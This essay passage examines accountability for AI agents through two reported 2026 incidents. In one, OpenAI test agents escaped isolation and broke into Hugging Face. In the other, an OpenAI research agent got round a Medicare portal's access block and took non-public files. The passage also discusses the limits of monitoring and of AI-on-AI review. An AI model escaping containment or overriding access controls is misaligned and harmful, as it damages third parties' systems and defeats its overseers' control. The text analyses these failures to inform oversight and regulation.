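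The company's founders have also argued that AI which fully replaces workers will outcompete AI which only helps them, so a country that held out for augmentation would fall behind. If they are right, no country could follow Brynjolfsson's advice for long. But the prediction depends on costs that governments can change through taxes and liability, and it doesn't show that the result would be good. On wages, Besiroglu replied that people also get income from investments, rents and welfare payments. Many people own very little, however, and once their labour had no value they would depend on the machines' owners to support them, which is the trap Brynjolfsson described.

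Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argued in a 2025 essay that the cost of machine intelligence should eventually fall to nearly the cost of the electricity it uses, and that AI might do a decade's research in a year or even a month. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its earlier goal of an automated research "intern", and that people still set its research priorities.

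Some evidence supports the argument from cost. In April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied spent about $856 per developer on Claude Code. At 44 pull requests per developer that month, this is roughly $19 per pull request, much less than most programmers would charge. But the monthly spending per developer was about 20 times what it had been in July 2025, and it doesn't include the time people spend on review.

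Speed makes review harder too. Even if a machine quickly produced a decade's worth of research, people would need a decade to check it at the current pace. Machines could do the checking, and in the auto mode experiment a machine did it far better than people. But two AIs can err in the same cases, as Yasseri and colleagues warned that people and machines might. If similar training has left both unable to detect the same kind of error, the second will approve the first one's mistake. Planted errors would reveal this only if they included some that the company's models are known to miss.

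### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but between 11 and 13 July they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, where Mitchell and her colleagues had written their paper the year before. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI described their actions as an unintended result of trying to solve the test.

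Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and reported it publicly on 16 July. It suspected an AI agent but learned only the following week whose it was, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The public therefore knew which company was responsible about ten days after the attack began. That was fairly quick, but it depended on Hugging Face having the skill to notice the intrusion, which a small business might have missed.

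Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to talk of an AI going rogue. WTOP News quotes him as saying, "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." He also said that the system had followed specific instructions. That claim goes too far if it means someone had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face. But even if the agents were pursuing their goal too literally, like Wiener's bottle factory, the people who chose the goal would have to answer for it.

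OpenAI's staff had several weeks' notice that the isolation of models under test was not working. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone describe the company's admission, published on 26 August, that an internal team had seen these models reach the open internet in late May. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Staff could not have predicted the particular target, but the company's report makes it hard to defend OpenAI by appealing to Matthias's responsibility gap and arguing that nobody could have predicted what the agents would do.

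A person approving individual actions probably could not have prevented the attack, because around 700 agents took part and they did much of the work within 13 hours. Someone watching for the first sign of trouble, with the authority to stop the whole test, would have had a better chance and could have acted in May.

OpenAI answered for the incident in the sense that it published a long technical report and promised better monitoring and a central process for handling incidents. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own reports the same day, so readers did not have to rely entirely on the company's account. A US senator opened an inquiry in September. In early October, it was still unknown whether anyone would face a penalty.

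### The Medicare portal

The second incident had happened earlier but took much longer to become public. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine tried to get statistics from a web portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked access to some of the information, the agent found a way in and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Australian ministers called the effect minor.

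Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what happened next, using documents that the government released in November.

| Date | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, see the email | 84 |
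| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

The Australian government's own systems had not detected the agent. OpenAI found the incident only because, after the attack on Hugging Face, it reviewed what it described as billions of past agent runs. People could not have done this by hand, since at ten seconds per run, one person working full time would need about 1,400 years to check one billion. A program has to choose which runs people should look at, much as the Swedish program chose which mammograms needed a second radiologist.

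OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell the government, and did so by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Altman about a week before the email arrived. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed by the delay (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and set up an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

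It is not expected to face any further consequences. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no existing law. It also reports that the federal police had not investigated, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation doesn't establish that the agent acted legally.

In Tempe, prosecutors had a driver to charge, but here there was no operator to blame, and some of the blame fell on the agent instead. Albanese's office called it "a rogue AI agent", and he told reporters that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". That describes the agent's behaviour fairly well, but it also makes OpenAI's decisions easier to overlook. The company had given an internal model without the usual safeguards access to the open internet, and had no monitoring that caught the intrusion at the time.

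On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans a new AI regulator, and officials will look at making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent serious harm by its AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they support compulsory reporting, according to *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*, a Romanian news report.

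A three-day deadline that ran from a company's discovery of an incident would have cut nearly four weeks from the delay in this case, but not the 54 days before OpenAI had the incident on record. It might also discourage companies from looking for incidents. The government seems to have considered this, since it expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. It would also need to require companies to monitor for incidents, or use audits like those in Illinois to check that they do.

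The government has been slow to explain its own role. It published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so the public still can't read what the review concluded about why nobody noticed the intrusion. The emails about the delays in Canberra came out after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.
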